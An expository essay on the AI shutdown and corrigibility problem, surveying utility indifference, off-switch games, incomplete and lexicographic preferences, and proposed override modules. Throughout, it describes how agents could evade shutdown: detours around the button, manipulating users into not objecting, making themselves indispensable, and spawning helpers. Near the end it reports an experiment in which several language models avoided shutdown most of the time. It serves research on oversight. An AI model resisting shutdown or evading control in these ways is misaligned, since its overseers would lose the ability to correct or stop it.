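Nine robots in ten have the right reward function. In the tenth, a programmer got a sign wrong, so the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54, and both are more than 1. This robot treats the human's orders only as evidence about θ, so no order will change its choice. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50, which lowers her average by 2.5. She never gains more than 2, so she can't make up the loss. Her best possible average is −1.05.

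Carey then adds a shutdown button. The human can press it after the robot has started the risky action but before any damage is done, and shutting down is worth 0. The faulty robot ignores her because it still estimates that continuing is worth at least 2. It started out uncertain about θ, and that kind of uncertainty was supposed to make it defer, but the error is in a part of the model that the robot treats as certain.

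Now suppose the robot always shuts down when told to, and otherwise decides for itself. The human can order the safe action every time and press the button if the robot takes the risky one. A working robot earns her 1 and a faulty one 0, so she averages 0.9. (She averages 1.45 if she also lets the robot take the risky action when θ is 0.)

This works until the robot can get the same payoff by a route that avoids the state in which the button works. The faulty robot takes that route. Its reward function implies that a shutdown would be a mistake, so it doesn't expect the human to order one deliberately. But its model allows for occasional human error, and the detour prevents such an error from shutting it down.

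| Robot | What the human can average |
|---|---|
| Decides for itself, with or without a button | A loss |
| Always shuts down when told to | 0.9 or more |
| Same, but can avoid the button | A loss |
| Same, with a large reward for shutting down | 0 |
| Same, with compensation for shutting down, if the detour is slightly costly | 0.9 |
| Same, with compensation, if the detour is slightly profitable | A loss |

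A large reward for shutting down makes the faulty robot obey, but it also leads the working robots to shut down, so the human gets nothing.

The compensation in the last two rows comes from *utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010. A robot that shuts down receives the reward it would have expected from carrying on, so it has no reason to seek or avoid the button. In Carey's simple version, the designers calculate this amount from the point where the robot reaches the button. If the detour is slightly worse than the direct route, the robot goes past the button and stops when told to. But the detour could just as easily be slightly better, for instance because the robot can use the button's parts for something else, and then the robot takes the detour.

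Designers could raise the compensation to cancel the gain from any detour. The robot would then be indifferent between its options, and nothing would determine which one it chose. If the human broke the tie, the robot would defer whenever it could affect its chance of being shut down, and there would be little point in giving it any autonomy.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt worked out what such designs should aim for. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could talk a user out of ending the conversation, or it could end the conversation and open a new chat window. Let *H* = 0 mean that the human asks for shutdown, and *S* = 0 mean that the agent and any helpers it has created have shut down. Then *obedience* is the condition

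$$P(S = 0 \mid \text{do}(H = 0)) = 1.$$

The "do" means someone sets the request directly, regardless of what would normally lead to it. The condition therefore covers requests the human would never make in practice. It contains no reference to what she wants or what the agent believes about her.

The other two requirements in Carey and Everitt's definition of human control are *vigilance* (the human asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse) and *caution* (shutting down does no harm on average). Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

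An agent can serve someone well without being under their control. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates users into giving distorted instructions, works out what they really want, and does the opposite of what they say. The users get the right result, but if a user came to care only about being obeyed, this chatbot would be worse than one that had shut down. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent avoids this failure, for every change of mind that leaves the human vigilant, exactly when it is obedient and ensures that the human is vigilant.

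Indifference doesn't ensure vigilance. A later version, *causal indifference*, has the agent plan both for being told to shut down and for not being told, while ignoring its own influence on which happens. This gives it a reason to keep the switch working and to avoid creating helpers that ignore the switch. But in one of Carey and Everitt's examples, an action that slightly increases the agent's reward also stops some users from asking for shutdown when they should. Agents with either kind of indifference take that action. Although they obey every request they receive, users end up worse off on average than if the agent had shut down.

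Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises any task reward subject to the three conditions. However, vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility function, and they admit that designers who had that function could simply tell the agent to maximise it. Only obedience avoids this problem, but it still requires the agent to understand what shutdown is.

### Comparing only futures of the same length

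The philosopher Elliott Thornley traces the difficulty to a basic assumption about preferences. In Thorstad's account of the argument, an agent can prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, leave the button alone, or press it. Under six assumptions, the agent prevents the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and presses the button if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

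Thornley's solution is to give up *completeness*, the assumption that an agent can rank any two outcomes. His agent has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. Suppose that each booking is worth 40, that Rob will be shut down after either one booking or ten, and that disabling the shutdown button takes effort worth 1.

| | Shut down after one booking | Shut down after ten |
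|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 40 | 400 |
| Disable the button | 39 | 399 |

If disabling the button guaranteed ten bookings, an ordinary Rob who thought both columns equally likely would expect 399 from disabling it and 220 from leaving it alone. Thornley's Rob compares the two options within each column, and he leaves the button alone because disabling it is worse in both. This holds even if he is badly wrong about what a booking is worth, because only the cost of disabling the button matters.

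But this works only if disabling the button leaves Rob worse off. If he could gain 1 unit in each column by taking it apart, he would do so, just as the indifferent robot took the profitable detour. *Corrigibility Transformation* also points out that such an agent's choices can depend heavily on what would happen in a very unlikely case, which can hurt its performance or even make it resist correction again.

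### Strict priority and fixed costs

Another approach is to make the agent's preference about shutdown depend on the command. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something unmentionable but drops it when asked. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the preference about shutdown is independent of the task, a robot can comply in every case only if that preference changes with the command. The simplest version gives the robot a bonus γ for doing as it is told:

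$$\text{value} = \gamma \times [\text{complies}] + \text{value of the task}.$$

In the hotel example, no hotel is worth more than 90 to Alice, so if Rob treats her "no" as a command, any γ above 90 makes him accept it, whatever he believes about her wants or her reliability. But if ignoring one command let him make ten bookings, γ would have to exceed 900. Benavoli and colleagues point out that γ has to grow with the number of tasks, which may have no limit. An infinite γ doesn't work either, because every obedient plan would then have the same infinite value, and Rob would have no reason to choose a good hotel over a bad one.

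They therefore recommend *lexicographic* preferences, under which the robot compares its options on compliance first and considers the task only to break ties. They advise building these preferences in rather than having the robot learn them from people's choices. If the data don't record whether anyone had given a command, the robot learns whether people chose shutdown more often than not, and then always seeks shutdown or always resists it.

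Strict priority works badly when the robot is unsure whether it is complying. Benavoli and colleagues note that a strict rule against killing could stop a robot from driving out for coffee, since any drive might kill someone. They argue that a shutdown command is much clearer and assume that people make no errors in giving it. But if a bad line left Rob only 99.9% sure that Alice had said yes, strict priority would have him call back until he was certain, however good the hotel. With γ = 100, the remaining 0.1% doubt would count for only 0.1 units, and he would book.

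Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses finite weights and limits how much the task can be worth. The agent has five separate scores, in order of priority, for deferring, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Each of the first four is weighted heavily enough that the scores below it can't outweigh it. Nayebi proves that, in a single round of the off-switch game with different information on each side, this agent always waits for the human. It waits even if she is unreliable, because its reason for waiting doesn't depend on the quality of her answer. The drawback is that it waits just as readily when the answer hardly matters.

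Nayebi also bounds the chance of failure when the agent learns its scores imperfectly, but the bound depends on the largest error in any situation. With weights of 8, 6, 4, 3 and 1, a task score between −1 and 1, and perfect planning, an error of at most 0.01 in the total score keeps the chance of failure below 7% in the most favourable case. An error of 0.15 in a single situation raises the bound to 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A sign error, or a detour that the score for keeping the switch usable does not account for, could easily be that large.

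### Goals that accept correction

*Corrigibility Transformation* avoids the need for a large bonus. It starts with any goal and gives the agent a way to reject corrections that requires no sacrifice, so the agent has no reason to make one to avoid them by other means. For each action, the agent estimates how well the original goal would be achieved if it took that action and rejected all corrections. Its immediate reward is this estimate, whether or not it actually rejects them, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts them. The agent cares only about this immediate reward.

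Suppose Rob expects 40 from a booking, and could spend 1 unit on unplugging the switch before Alice can stop him. Under the new goal his options are worth the following:

| | Reject corrections | Accept corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Book | 40 | 40 + δ |
| Unplug the switch, then book | 39 | 39 + δ |

Rob books and accepts corrections, even if δ is only 0.01. If Alice stops him, he still gets 40, because the reward depends on the estimate, not the result. Even a badly wrong estimate doesn't change this, since any error affects both columns equally.

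In a test on a small grid, an agent had to get past two kinds of tile to reach a goal. Both kinds could shut it down, but only one did so through the proper channel, and the agent was supposed to disable only the other. Agents with the transformed goal usually did this, while agents with ordinary goals, agents with an extra reward for being corrected, and agents programmed to accept proper corrections almost never did. In a second test, agents picked fruit and could be corrected if they picked unripe fruit under supervision. Agents with a large reward for being corrected did fairly well, but they often ignored ripe fruit next to them and went looking for a correction. This is a milder form of the problem Carey found with rewarding shutdown.

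The guarantee assumes that someone has defined the proper channels for correction and ensured that disrupting them reduces the agent's reward. It doesn't deter an agent from blocking a correction when doing so doesn't reduce its reward, and the agent still has an incentive to block one when doing so increases its reward. *Corrigibility Transformation* also points out that an agent that accepts every correction may do permanent damage before one arrives, or may do work so far beyond human understanding that nobody knows what to correct.

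None of this ensures that an agent asks when it should. In the scheme with strict priority, whether the robot asks about the task still depends on what it has learned, and Benavoli and colleagues had already shown that a robot with no uncertainty never defers to a fallible person. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies the reverse case, where the human can't override the agent once it decides to act, so safety depends on the agent asking first. In a grid world with lava, the agent learned to ask near the lava and to act alone elsewhere. This result depended on the designer setting suitable penalties for asking, supervising and breaking safety rules.

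### Mistaken and coerced commands

Milli and colleagues showed that a robot with the right model can do better by disobeying people when they are wrong, but designers don't know whether the robot's model is right. In the hotel example with 2% of answers misleading, making Rob defer loses Alice 0.32 units on average if his beliefs are right, but gains her about 7.5 if the hotel's value lies between −40 and 60. Designers who put the chance of the second case above about 4% should therefore make him defer.

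Coercion is harder to deal with. Benavoli and colleagues find that a person has no reason to lie to a robot that serves her, but accept that deception may arise when several people and machines are involved. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions, including malicious ones. According to the paper, designing agents that accept legitimate correction but refuse misuse is an unsolved problem. Carey and Everitt likewise expect designers to restrict what users can order an agent to do.

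A partial answer is to let the override stop the agent but not direct it. A thief with Alice's phone could then cancel her hotel but couldn't have Rob empty her bank account. This helps only where stopping is safe. If every other hotel is full, a false no leaves Alice at the station overnight, and a false shutdown of a system that runs an electricity network could be far worse. Benavoli and colleagues compare this to an aircraft's autopilot, which people can switch off safely because a qualified pilot can take over.

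Designers could require compliance only in the catastrophic cases that Thorstad focuses on. This would reduce the harm from bad commands, and he argues that existing solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance. But someone has to judge whether a case is catastrophic. If the robot judges, a sign error may lead it to mistake a catastrophe for a success.

### What the override has to recognise

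A built-in override relies on its own model, which can also be wrong. Carey describes a robot that treats two different actions as one. When the human picks the better action, the robot doesn't record which of the two she chose, so its predictions of her appear perfect. When the robot acts, it performs the worse one. If the better action were shutting down, the robot could ignore that instruction forever without detecting that it had disobeyed.

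Whether a language model allows itself to be shut down can depend heavily on how its instructions are worded. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown 88 to 95% of the time. Asking the models to allow the shutdown reduced this rate to 2% or less for the OpenAI models, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then tested three leading models and found that they stopped resisting once the instructions explained that they could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. At least some of the apparent defiance may therefore have been confusion about how to comply.

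The override also has to identify who is entitled to give the command. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that the developer, the company that deploys an agent and the person using it may all have a claim on its behaviour, and that deciding between them is partly a question of governance. The override must also detect when the agent has fully stopped. Cutting the power is enough to stop a simple machine, but an advanced agent may have passed its work on to other agents that are still running.

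Carey proposes a small, separate override module, simple enough for people to verify its code, that would watch for shutdown commands and overrule everything else. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it, even if the reward function, the prior and the list of actions are all wrong. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't construct one.

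The module should be much easier to get right than an account of what Alice wants. A command is an observable event, so engineers can test the module by pressing the button and seeing whether the machine stops. They can't test an inferred want this way, because behaviour alone doesn't reveal what Alice wants, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows.

Ensuring that the rest of the system doesn't interfere with the switch is harder. An agent that follows the strict priority rule, or Nayebi's agent, can reject a rewarding action that interferes with the switch only if it recognises the interference. That requires a model of how the agent's actions, including ones nobody has thought of, affect the switch and anyone who might use it. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent that someone has tampered with will ever violate these safety properties, although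 checks over a limited period are feasible.

An agent can also interfere without disabling the switch. *The Veto Variable* points out that an agent can protect people's welfare and their formal right to overrule it while making them less likely to use that right. To rule this out, designers need to say when a person's decision not to object is sound. That again requires Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition, which raises the question of what the person really wants. Rules about honesty and limited side effects can help without a full answer to that question, but they do little for polite Alice, who misleads Rob even though he does not manipulate her.
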